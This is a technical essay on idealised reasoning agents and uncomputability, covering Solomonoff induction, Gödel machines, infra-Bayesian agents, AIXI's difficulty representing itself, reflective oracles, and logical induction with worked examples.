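Dai expected the complaint that the losses become rare too quickly, so he proposed a sequence S that grows more slowly. Each term is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe, given the earlier terms. Taken literally, this definition doesn't give him what he needs, because it keeps every term below 2^101, since there are fewer than 2^101 descriptions of up to 100 bits. "Always bet 1" therefore earns at most 2 per run, and may earn less than the 1 that "always bet 0" earns.

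The example improves if each term must also be larger than the last, as Dai seems to have intended. Numbers just above the last term have short descriptions, such as "the last term plus 5", so S has to skip them. If it skips at least 2^80 numbers each time, then after about a million runs every run is longer than 2^100, and "always bet 1" wins each of them. Each term exceeds the last by at most 2^101, so new runs keep arriving at a moderate pace. But M can also learn the rule "expect a 1 until the run is 2^80 longer than the last one", which is always right, so the bettor eventually stops losing money in those rounds.

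Dai's older version of the busy beaver example, from 2008, relied on the opposite mistake, which a different bet makes costly. Late in a long run, M gives too little probability to another 0 ever arriving. Suppose that in every round a bookmaker offers a ticket for 1/100 that pays 1 when the next 0 arrives, however late. A person who knows the definition of the sequence always buys. The Solomonoff bettor buys early in the run, but stops once the run has outlasted every length with a reasonably short description, because all the remaining lengths together then have much less weight than "1s forever". It misses a profit of 0.99 in every remaining round of the run. This happens again in each later run, because the lengths take ever more bits to describe while "1s forever" still has a short description.

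The person can't predict when the 0 will come any better than M can. Any computable probability distribution over the length of a run has a computable median, and long enough runs exceed any length that a fixed program computes from the earlier runs. The person's advantage is being certain that a 0 will come, which doesn't require a probability for each possible length.

The person also starts with the definition of the sequence, but including it in M's data wouldn't fully remove the difference. M's hypotheses would then include programs that read the definition and prove facts about the runs, but each hypothesis must still give probabilities for the next bit. None can express "a 0 will certainly come, but later than any time a program can work out". Two predictors with equal log loss may therefore still make different decisions when a bet pays on an event with no computable deadline.

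### Gödel machines

A week after proposing the game, Dai recalled that an existing design used comparisons of this kind. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described an agent that changes its own program when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The agent starts with any ordinary method for choosing actions. It also runs a program that searches for proofs, using axioms about the agent's hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. If the search finds a proof that switching to a program q now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, the agent switches. The program q may replace any of the old code, including the proof searcher.

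Schmidhuber proved that such a switch is always better than waiting for an alternative that the search might find later. The proof is short, because the value of continuing to search already includes every later switch. He assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the result holds only if they are also right about utility, since consistent axioms can imply false statements. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever find an improvement. Gödel's theorem implies that the agent must ignore some good changes because it can't prove they are good.

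The proof only has to show which utility is higher. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher may clearly be worth the few steps it takes, whatever the exact utilities are. Schmidhuber applied the same reasoning to uncomputable environments. Their descriptions are finite texts, so an agent may be able to prove that a strategy is best without computing what the environment will do. If no such proof exists, he argued, people have no fundamental advantage either. In Dai's game, an agent with the definition among its axioms could prove that every run after round 117 is longer than 2^100, and use this to justify switching to "always bet 1".

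Dai wanted to go further. People act on mathematical claims they consider likely, so he thought a machine should also adopt improvements that are likely but unproven. He also wanted it not to be limited to fixed axioms about its environment, as a Gödel machine is. Schmidhuber held that any assumption about the environment can be formalised, but Dai had concluded from his version of Berry's paradox that "the environment probably has a short mathematical description" could not be.

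### Choosing for the worst case

Demski returned to incomplete models in *The Importance of Uncomputable Models* (2009). He argued that people and computers can both benefit from models with "holes", which are meaningful questions that no computation can definitively answer. An agent with such a model still has to decide what to do when an action's value depends on a hole.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, gives a general answer. The agent considers a whole set of probability distributions and doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. It values an action by its expected reward under the least favourable member, and chooses the action for which this value is highest. In symbols, the value of a reward f under a set Ψ is

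E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], taken over all distributions μ in Ψ.

For Dai's game after round 117, let Ψ be the set of all distributions in which each run has more than 2^100 1s. In any round, some distribution in Ψ gives 0 no chance, so a bet on 0 is worth nothing in the worst case. A bet on 1 is worth 2^(−100). The agent therefore always bets on 1, using one fact that it can prove, without estimating BB(8).

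The ticket is harder for this approach. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, require each set to be closed, meaning it contains the limits of its members. Suppose a set includes distributions in which the next 0 comes later and later. Their limit, in the usual sense for infinite sequences, is a distribution in which the 0 never comes. The set must include that distribution too, so the ticket is worth nothing in the worst case.

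Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proves a learning result for a list of such sets, each of which describes the data only partly. If the true source belongs to one of them, the forecasts converge to that set. For example, a set might require every second bit to match the bit before it and leave the other bits free. The true source could then be uncomputable, with the free bits coming from a halting box. Unlike the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues on copied bits, Kosoy's result also covers sets that fix only a probability, such as a 90% chance that the two bits match. Her forecasts converge in a weaker sense than the one in which M's predictions about the entire future approach the truth.

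For agents that act, Appel and Kosoy let an adversary choose any distribution in the true set at each step, taking the past into account. They define regret as the best guaranteed reward per step, multiplied by the number of steps, minus the agent's expected total reward. Their upper and lower bounds determine when an agent can keep its regret below the number of steps raised to some power less than 1. In two special cases, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 times as many steps, the average regret per step is about a tenth as large. They don't claim that their algorithms are computationally efficient.

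*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working agent of this type. The agent handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Each element of the agent's set is a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and assigns a reward f the value λ · E_μ[f] + b. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the offset records what they would have been worth, so the agent's original plan remains the best one by the agent's own standard. With only one element in the set, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one.

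In one test, an arm that usually gave better rewards could also lose the agent 1,000 points, and 99% of the simulated worlds contained this trap. A Bayesian agent that expected it in only 1% of worlds had a median regret of about 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct 99% prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds contained the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it doesn't yet achieve the square-root growth that Appel and Kosoy proved possible in their two cases.

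## Whether AIXI can represent itself or other agents like it

The agents discussed so far act on the world from outside it. A real agent runs on hardware inside the world, where it may meet other agents of its own kind. This creates a special difficulty for AIXI. Nobody knows whether a halting box could exist, but if someone built AIXI, the world would contain at least one uncomputable object that mattered to AIXI's plans.

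### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

The universal prior M belongs to its own hypothesis class as a source of data, but rescaled M, whose next-symbol probabilities add up to 1, does not. Any source in the class whose probabilities always add up to 1 is computable, so rescaled M would have to be computable to belong. But rescaled M dominates every computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument no computable predictor can dominate them all.

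AIXI's policy is outside the class too. Suppose AIXI plays a game against a second AIXI and observes its moves. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, the second AIXI has exactly one move after any history, so this environment is deterministic. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use the fact that any deterministic environment in AIXI's class is computable. A program can predict the next observation by raising its estimates of each possible observation's probability until one passes 1/2. So if the class contained the environment with the second AIXI, a program could calculate AIXI's moves, which is impossible.

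This gap between an agent and its hypotheses is common. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, because it must find the best response to a mixture of environments.

AIXI might still predict another AIXI well. If the sequence of moves the two produce is computable, say because both cooperate forever, some program in the class prints it and each AIXI will learn it. But in some games they can't both learn to predict each other. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. If two AIXIs that cared only about the current round both learned to predict each other, the first would always match and the second would always mismatch, which is impossible.

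AIXItl is computable, so AIXI can represent it, but AIXItl is too slow to be one of its own candidates. With a length limit l of 1,000 bits, each cycle takes about 10^301 times as long as its time limit t. Raising t doesn't help, because AIXItl's running time rises in proportion, and raising l increases the ratio.

Rob Bensinger, who criticised AIXI on LessWrong, added that AIXItl is longer than its own length limit. That need not be true, since a program for AIXItl consists of some fixed code and the numbers l and t. If the code took 50,000 bits and t had a short description, the program would fit within a limit of a million bits. AIXItl would still exceed its own time limit, so it can't simulate itself. But one of its short, fast programs could use a general fact about it, such as that two copies with the same history choose the same action.

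### The robot and the anvil

Bensinger argued that AIXI would behave badly as a physical machine, even with unlimited computing power. AIXI's hypotheses are about what it will observe after each action, and none of them describes AIXI's own calculations as events in the world, so no amount of evidence could convince AIXI that it exists. He compared this split between AIXI's calculations and the world to Descartes's separation of mind and body.

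Bensinger imagined a robot controlled by AIXI that drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. He argued that even if AIXI had learned a lot about anvils by then, it would never come to expect its own death, because a program whose output stops or goes blank when the anvil lands will always be longer than some program that matches the data so far and then continues differently. He also expected that AIXI would see no point in upgrading its hardware, because it doesn't identify its reasoning with what the hardware does.

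An anonymous specialist on AIXI replied that the agent doesn't need to know its own algorithm to avoid these mistakes. For AIXI, death is no different from seeing "black" forever while receiving the lowest possible reward, and a program can produce that. AIXI may drop the anvil before it has learned the danger, but so may a person or any other agent that learns. The specialist also considered hardware tampering that, after cycle 718, makes the command for one arm move the other. AIXI will think it gave the usual command and observe the wrong arm moving. This is another computable environment, so AIXI can learn to deal with it. The specialist accepted that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but doubted that people can fully understand theirs.

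The specialist is right that AIXI can represent all these regularities. Whether it would expect the anvil to end its observations depends on the lengths of the programs. If two programs have made the same predictions so far, only their lengths can make AIXI favour one over the other. If the program in which the camera goes dark is 30 bits longer, AIXI considers it about a billion times less likely. But that program could also be the shorter one. If the simplest program that fits the data simulates the physics of the room, including the camera and its cable, the picture goes dark when the anvil crushes the camera, and the program would need extra code to keep the picture going. Bensinger himself thought that AIXItl could learn about its computer from the computer's shadow, its reflection or the dent it made in a wall.

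Bensinger's point about upgrades is stronger for approximations. The specialist noted that a chip that runs AIXI exactly needs no upgrade, but an approximation would benefit from a faster processor. An approximation that plans with AIXI's formula assumes its future choices will be perfect, so it assigns no value to hardware that would improve them. A Gödel machine avoids this problem because its axioms describe its own hardware and code.

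### Questions with random answers

Adding a halting box to AIXI's hypotheses wouldn't bring AIXI into its own class. An agent that plans over machines with such a box is more powerful than those machines, so it would need the next box up to represent itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a device that avoids this regress. It answers questions about machines that can flip coins and can consult the same device. Each question names a machine T and a fraction p, and asks whether the probability that T outputs 1 is greater than p. If T always stops with an output of 0 or 1, the rules are:

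- if the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes;
- if the probability is less than p, it answers no;
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

The third rule prevents the contradiction that usually makes such oracles impossible. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the machine would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes, and would always output 1 if the oracle always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

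The oracle's probability of answering yes depends on the question. If the machine asks about 0.3 instead, its probability of outputting 1 must be exactly 0.3, so the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all questions at once, even though the machines' questions about each other may be circular.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with a single question. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities of the two outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that works out what would happen after each action and then outputs 1 with probability

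(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2.

Averaged over possible outcomes, this probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. Suppose action 0 pays $20, action 1 pays $15, and utility is the payment divided by $20. The probability is then (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. The world may contain other agents that ask about this one, but no agent has to simulate the others endlessly, because each asks the oracle one question and acts on the answer.

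Suppose the second player in Matching Pennies chose heads more than half the time. The first player would then always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for every other imbalance, so each player must choose heads exactly half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to borderline questions.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Every Nash equilibrium also corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two drivers only want to be on the same side of the road, one oracle puts them both on the left and another puts them both on the right. So the theory explains how the agents can have consistent beliefs about each other, but when there are several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they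 play.

### Why a reflective oracle is not a halting box

If a machine might run forever, the rules don't always fix the oracle's answer. Suppose a machine T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, the oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, but it can give any answer in between. If another machine runs a program and outputs 1 when the program stops, it has no output when the program runs forever. The oracle may still answer yes in that case, so we can't use its answer to tell whether the program stops.

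Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle can be limit computable. Their procedure lists all possible questions. At stage k it considers tables that give the chance of a yes for each of the first k questions, to the nearest 2^(−k). For each table, it runs the machines in those questions for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and rejects the table if the outputs already show that it breaks the rules for a reflective oracle. Otherwise it tries to extend the table to more questions and finer fractions, backtracking when every extension fails. Because a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of tables never fails, and the procedure eventually settles on one.

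No machine can solve the halting problem with this oracle. If one could, it could also calculate any limit computable quantity to any accuracy, including the oracle's own probability of answering yes. The machine designed to contradict the oracle could then calculate the answer to the question about itself, instead of asking, and do the opposite with certainty, so random answers would no longer prevent the contradiction. Agents can therefore have a hypothesis class that contains themselves but excludes a halting box's full sequence of answers. This means that the complaint that AIXI can't represent halting boxes is separate from the complaint that it can't represent itself.

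The version of AIXI built on this oracle is also easier to approximate than the original. Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective AIXI has a randomized anytime algorithm, whereas the known bounds allow exact AIXI to be as high as Δ3. The improvement makes sense because the oracle addresses both causes of AIXI's extra uncomputability, which were ties and worlds that end. It breaks ties at random and assigns the missing probability of worlds that end to definite observations.

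### Grains of truth

When several agents learn about each other, each one's prior must give some probability to what the others actually do, which game theorists call a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players in an endlessly repeated game have a grain of truth and maximise expected reward, their play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that gives every player a grain of truth, because each player's best strategy must also be in the class.

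The condition holds in a small example from Leike and colleagues. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round t (possibly infinite) or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to this belief is a strategy of the same kind. But if the class of strategies also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class.

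We could add each missing best reply to the class, but Meulemans and colleagues explain that this process may never end. The first player's new strategy changes what the second player should expect, so the second player's new best reply may also be missing from the class. Adding that reply changes what the first player should expect.

Reflective oracles solve this problem for the class of environments that machines with access to such an oracle can produce. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that for every lower semicomputable prior over this class, a machine with the same oracle can compute the optimal policy. The class therefore includes computable games in which some players are Bayesian agents with priors over the class itself.

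A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good decisions. Leike and colleagues point out that in an unknown environment, one wrong action can cause a permanent loss. If an agent's prior makes some action look dangerous, the agent may avoid it forever and never find out that it is safe. To get around this, they use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were real, so it explores more. They prove that such agents approach a Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable multi-agent environment.

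In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and didn't fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known, repeated game. They supply the missing proof and extend reflective oracles from bits to larger sets of symbols. For unknown games, they show that there are limit-computable strategies such that, in any computable game, the probability that a player is within ε of the best reply approaches 1.

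The theorems assume that all the players use the same reflective oracle, so in effect they have agreed in advance how to resolve every circular question. The results also concern long-run behavior, and the players may approach a bad equilibrium, such as permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Self-AIXI looks one step ahead and predicts its own later behaviour instead of planning every later action. The original theory had to assume that the class of possible policies included an optimal one. Reflective oracles provide a class that does.

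### Agents that predict their own actions

A more direct way to put AIXI into its own world is to let M predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one predicting with probability 0.9 that it will press a button and the other with probability 0.1. When it considers pressing the button, it treats the first hypothesis as nine times as likely as the second. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as free choices, so choosing one doesn't count as evidence.

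Researchers had usually assumed that this approach would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter tested that assumption in a simple environment where each observation copies the last action. They show that for some sequence of actions, the total probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct observations falls to zero, while the probability ordinary AIXI assigns to them always stays at or above some fixed positive value. The proof uses the doubled sequence of Lattimore and colleagues, on which plain M keeps predicting that the data might end. With rescaled M, the joint agent learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions it takes, as long as the observations continue forever.

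The negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. A real joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce the bad sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would learn to act well in ordinary environments. They consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach, but see its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation because it makes it unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement. Like AIXI, the exact agent already has unlimited computing power, so an upgrade that added more would be useless to it.

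Meulemans and colleagues also have their agents predict their own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that produces the agent's actions and observations together. If these are ordinary programs, universes that contain such an agent fall outside the class for the same reason as before. The researchers solve this with a new oracle, which reports whether a universal mixture gives a certain next bit a probability greater than p after a given history. The machines in the mixture can consult the same oracle, and random answers to borderline questions again prevent contradictions. The researchers prove that such an oracle exists, and that the mixture's predictions about the entire future converge to the truth in any universe in the class.

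One reason for an agent to predict its own actions is that they can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that expects its opponent to make the same choice as itself with probability 0.9 expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. If it treated the opponent's choice as an independent coin flip, it would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Solomonoff's preference for short programs supports treating one's own choice as evidence about the opponent's. A universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than one with two equally complex but unrelated agents, because the program has to describe the agent only once.

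Decision theorists have long disputed whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way, and the convergence theorem doesn't settle the dispute. The theorem is about predicting what actually happens, while a decision also depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

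Like M, the new oracle leaves out the probability of machines that run forever, whereas a reflective oracle assigns it arbitrarily to 0 or 1. But with the new oracle, all the agents must share one prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions per action, so they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, although that number can grow over time. With a reflective oracle, agents can have different priors and plan over an unlimited future.

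## How a computable program can reason about uncomputable objects

A program can reason from the definition of a halting box or a reflective oracle, even though no program can compute the outputs of either. The most direct way is to search for proofs.

### Proving facts about Omega

A program can list every proof from a fixed set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. For some universal machines, it can establish some digits of Omega by finding proofs of whether certain short programs halt.

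| Program | Weight | What the search has proved |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | halts |
| 010 | 1/8 | halts |
| 10 | 1/4 | never halts |
| 110 | 1/8 | never halts |
| 0110 | 1/16 | never halts |
| 1110 | 1/16 | never halts |

The two programs that halt have a total weight of 3/8, so Omega is at least 3/8. The four that never halt have a total weight of 1/2, so Omega is at most 1/2, and it must be less because it is irrational. Every number that is at least 3/8 and less than 1/2 starts with 0.011 in binary, which gives the first three digits. Running programs gives only the lower bound. The upper bound requires proofs that programs run forever, like those that Coq checked for BB(5). By Chaitin's theorem, no formal system can determine more than finitely many digits, so these proofs eventually run out.

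### Whether this counts as reasoning about Omega

A dataset could consist of statements about Omega, each followed by a 1 if PA has a proof of the statement with at most a million symbols, and by a 0 otherwise. One of M's programs predicts these bits by searching for the proofs. This rule is computable and always right, so by the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues, rescaled M learns to predict the bits wherever the statements come from. It is less clear whether M is reasoning about Omega or only predicting text that mentions it.

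A similar question came up in the online discussion of Alice and the orb, where a critic of Solomonoff induction argued that it can't contemplate an uncomputable world. A person can say "suppose the world is non computable", and the critic asked how a program could express that. Another participant answered that a program could express it the same way a person does, and noted that the language model GPT-4 can write the sentence.

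The critic replied that Solomonoff induction's hypotheses consist of instructions such as "add 1 to register A", not statements in English, and that these instructions are about registers rather than the outside world. We might have to study millions of instructions to find out that a program was doing non-Euclidean geometry, and its assumptions about the world could still be unclear. If a program calculates with rounded numbers, they might stand for exact real numbers in nature, or the hypothesis might be that nature itself rounds. Human scientists who round their numbers can explain which of these they mean.

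The critic is right that M can't distinguish two readings of a program that lead to the same predictions, but many differences between readings do affect predictions. The critic also asked whether a program that uses a pseudo-random number generator is committed to real randomness in the world. M's class contains both pseudo-random and truly random sources. A generator with a 64-bit seed becomes fully predictable once the data determine the seed, while a fair coin never does, so M can learn which of the two fits better.

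GPT-4's ability to write the sentence is weak evidence, because a program that only stores the sentence can print it too. What a program can do with the sentence matters more. Suppose two programs both predict the text of a paper about Omega, one from a stored copy and the other by deriving each line from Omega's definition. Only the second can also derive a correct verdict on a statement that no paper has discussed. Deriving such verdicts is much of what mathematicians do with Omega. Mathematicians can't compute Omega either, so anyone who denies that the program's symbols refer to Omega has to explain how a mathematician's symbols do.

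Even if we accept this, the reasoning happens inside one of M's hypotheses. M itself assigns probabilities only to data, so we can't condition it on the sentence "this device is a halting box" and work out what follows. A program must assign probabilities to sentences to support that kind of reasoning.

### Prices for sentences

Ordinary probability theory can't supply those probabilities to a program with limited time. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that mathematical fact follows from every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

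*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners that haven't finished thinking. Such a reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day as proofs slowly come in. By day n, for instance, it might have seen every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The probabilities act as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives the sentence a probability of 0.3 must buy or sell shares at 30 cents.

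A trader is a program that, on day n, produces a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. Its computing time can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in what it buys. Without this rule, a trader could exploit a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. It would buy below 50 cents, sell at 50 or above, and profit whatever the price. A trader whose orders change continuously, and who buys at some prices and sells at others, must make no trade at some price in between, and the market can set that price.

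Many sentences in a trader's portfolio may still be neither proved nor disproved, so Garrabrant and colleagues value the portfolio in every possible "world". A world is a way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the proofs so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the stream contains a proof of "A or B", the portfolio is worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead even if nobody ever proves A or B separately.

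A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds still possible on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader exploits them. In symbols, let Tᵢ be the trades on day i, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be their total value in world W, including the cash paid or received. The criterion is that for no trader is the set

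{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W still possible on day n }

bounded below but unbounded above. A market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail. A trader could buy one share a day, risking a limited amount until the proof arrived and gaining 50 cents a day without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every stream of proofs, some computable algorithm satisfies the criterion. Their algorithm goes through a list of all the traders and combines more and more of them into one "supertrader". Because the orders are continuous, the algorithm can find prices each day at which the supertrader can gain almost nothing by trading.

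### A program whose halting is unproved

Nobody has proved whether Antihydra, the six-state machine with the Collatz-like problem, ever stops. Let A be the sentence "Antihydra stops", and suppose A's price in a market based on PA falls towards zero. A trader buys one share when the price first drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader spends less than $1 in total.

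After k purchases, the trader is more than k − 1 dollars ahead in any world where A is true. Such worlds remain possible as long as no proof rules A out. If the price went to zero without such a proof, k would grow forever and the trader would exploit the market. So in a logical inductor, the price of A can go to zero only if PA proves that Antihydra never stops. By the symmetric argument, the price can go to 1 only if PA proves that Antihydra stops. The full proof also smooths the trader's orders to make them continuous.

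There are three possible outcomes:

- Antihydra stops. Its run is then a proof of A, and the price goes to 1.
- Antihydra never stops and PA proves this. The price goes to 0.
- Antihydra never stops but PA can't prove it. The price settles somewhere strictly between 0 and 1.

In the third case, the inductor never rules out a false sentence, because PA doesn't disprove it. PA is also true of number systems with extra "nonstandard" numbers, larger than every ordinary whole number, and in some of these systems Antihydra stops after a nonstandard number of steps.

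The inductor learns to give some false sentences low prices without waiting for their refutations. Let Aₙ be the sentence "Antihydra stops within 2ⁿ steps". If Antihydra never stops, PA refutes every Aₙ, since a proof can simply list the steps. Suppose the price of Aₙ on day n kept returning to 10 cents or more. A trader could sell a share for 10 cents, wait for the refutation, and then do the same with a later Aₙ. It would never risk more than 90 cents at a time, and would make $100 after 1,000 rounds. The price must therefore stay below 10 cents from some day on, and likewise for any other threshold. The inductor sets this low price by day n, although running Antihydra for 2ⁿ steps could take far longer. Any computable function can replace 2ⁿ here, however fast it grows.

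Garrabrant and colleagues prove a matching result for programs that halt. If a fast program generates a list of programs that all halt, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the nth program halts" approaches 1 as n grows, no matter how long the programs take to run.

The inductor also comes to trust its own axioms in this way. The probability it assigns on day n to "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The probability it assigns to "PA is consistent" stays below 1, because Gödel's theorem prevents PA from proving that sentence. Like mathematicians' trust in ZF, the inductor's trust in its axioms doesn't require the kind of insight that Lucas and Penrose attributed to people.

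The results for Omega are weaker. PA proves that each binary digit of Omega is either 0 or 1, so the prices of "the nth digit is 0" and "the nth digit is 1" on day n add up to nearly $1 for large n. We might also expect each price to approach 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for sequences that no trader can predict, but it requires PA to prove or refute every sentence in the sequence, and PA can do this for only finitely many digits of Omega. The theorem does apply to very late decimal digits of π, if those are as hard to predict as they seem, so the price of "this digit is 7" is about 10 cents.

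### Supposing that a device is a halting box

A logical inductor can also reason about a device in the physical world. For each program i, we can add a symbol bᵢ to the language for "the device outputs 1 for program i", with no axioms about these symbols. The claim that the device is a halting box is then an infinite list of sentences, each of the form "bᵢ is true exactly when program i stops". A program can print this list, and the list is consistent with PA if PA is consistent.

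Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any such list, the inductor's limiting probability that the first n sentences are all true stays above some fixed positive number as n grows. The inductor therefore gives the halting box a positive probability, as Dai wanted a reasoner to do.

A logical inductor can also suppose that a claim C is true. The price of a sentence B given C is the price of "B and C" divided by the price of C, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices also form a logical inductor, with C as an extra axiom. (They cap the ratio at 1 because early prices can be inconsistent. If "B and C" cost 12 cents and C cost 1 cent, the ratio would be 12.) The same result holds for a list of suppositions that a fast program can generate. For example, given that the device is a halting box and that it outputs 1 for program 17, the price of "program 17 stops" goes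 to 1. A program can therefore express the critic's "suppose the world is non computable" by conditioning on a sentence or list of sentences, as it would for any other supposition.

As with Demski's logical prior, the inductor can accept the claim without knowing the box's answers. Its total log loss on those answers may therefore be infinite, even though it considers a halting box possible.

### A computable process with an uncomputable limit

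Every price in a logical inductor converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices, P∞, are limit computable because a program can compute the prices on each day n, and these converge to P∞.

P∞ obeys the laws of probability and assigns probability 1 to every sentence PA proves and 0 to every sentence it refutes. No program can compute P∞, even to within 1/4. If one could, we could write a program D that computes the estimate for "D outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D always finishes, so PA proves what it outputs. If D outputs 1, P∞ of that sentence is 1, so the estimate was at least 3/4 and D would have output 0. If D outputs 0, P∞ of that sentence is 0, so the estimate was at most 1/4 and D would have output 1.

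To use P∞ for predicting data, let the symbols b₁, b₂ and so on stand for the bits of the data, and let P∞(x) be the probability that the data begin with x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

P∞(x) > C · M(x), for every finite string x,

where C is a fixed number above zero. P∞'s total log loss on any data can therefore exceed M's by at most a constant. They also prove that M doesn't dominate P∞, so the dominance is strict. M's loss exceeds P∞'s by 100 bits on some strings, by 1,000 on others, and so on without limit.

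The difference comes from data about logic. Suppose the nth bit of the data, bₙ, records whether the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. P∞ gives positive probability to sequences that assign a truth value to every sentence without contradicting PA. As with the halting box, this is because a program can print the statement "bₙ is true exactly when sentence n is true" for each n.

M gives such sequences a total probability of zero. Suppose it didn't. Then a universal machine fed with coin flips would print one of these sequences with positive probability, and by a standard theorem about probability, some finite run of flips would raise that probability above 90%. To answer whether a given program p outputs 1, we start the machine with that run and simulate the possible later flips until one answer has more than 40% of the total probability. This always happens, because the outcomes that print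 one of these sequences make up more than 90% and each gives one of two answers, so at least one answer must get more than 45%.

If p outputs 0 or 1, every successful outcome gives the right answer, so the wrong one gets at most 10% and the vote is correct. But we can write a new D that runs the vote on itself and outputs the opposite of the result. So M can't give these sequences a positive probability.

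This argument doesn't apply to P∞. Its estimates can fall as well as rise, so it isn't the output distribution of any machine fed with coin flips. But P∞ doesn't dominate every limit computable probability measure, since by Hutter's theorem no limit computable prior does.

### What holds on a particular day

An agent that has to act on day n has only that day's prices. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, these prices form a finite table, and every sentence outside the table has a price of zero. If the agent must predict each bit by a computable deadline, it is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument it fails on some computable sequence that P∞ would learn.

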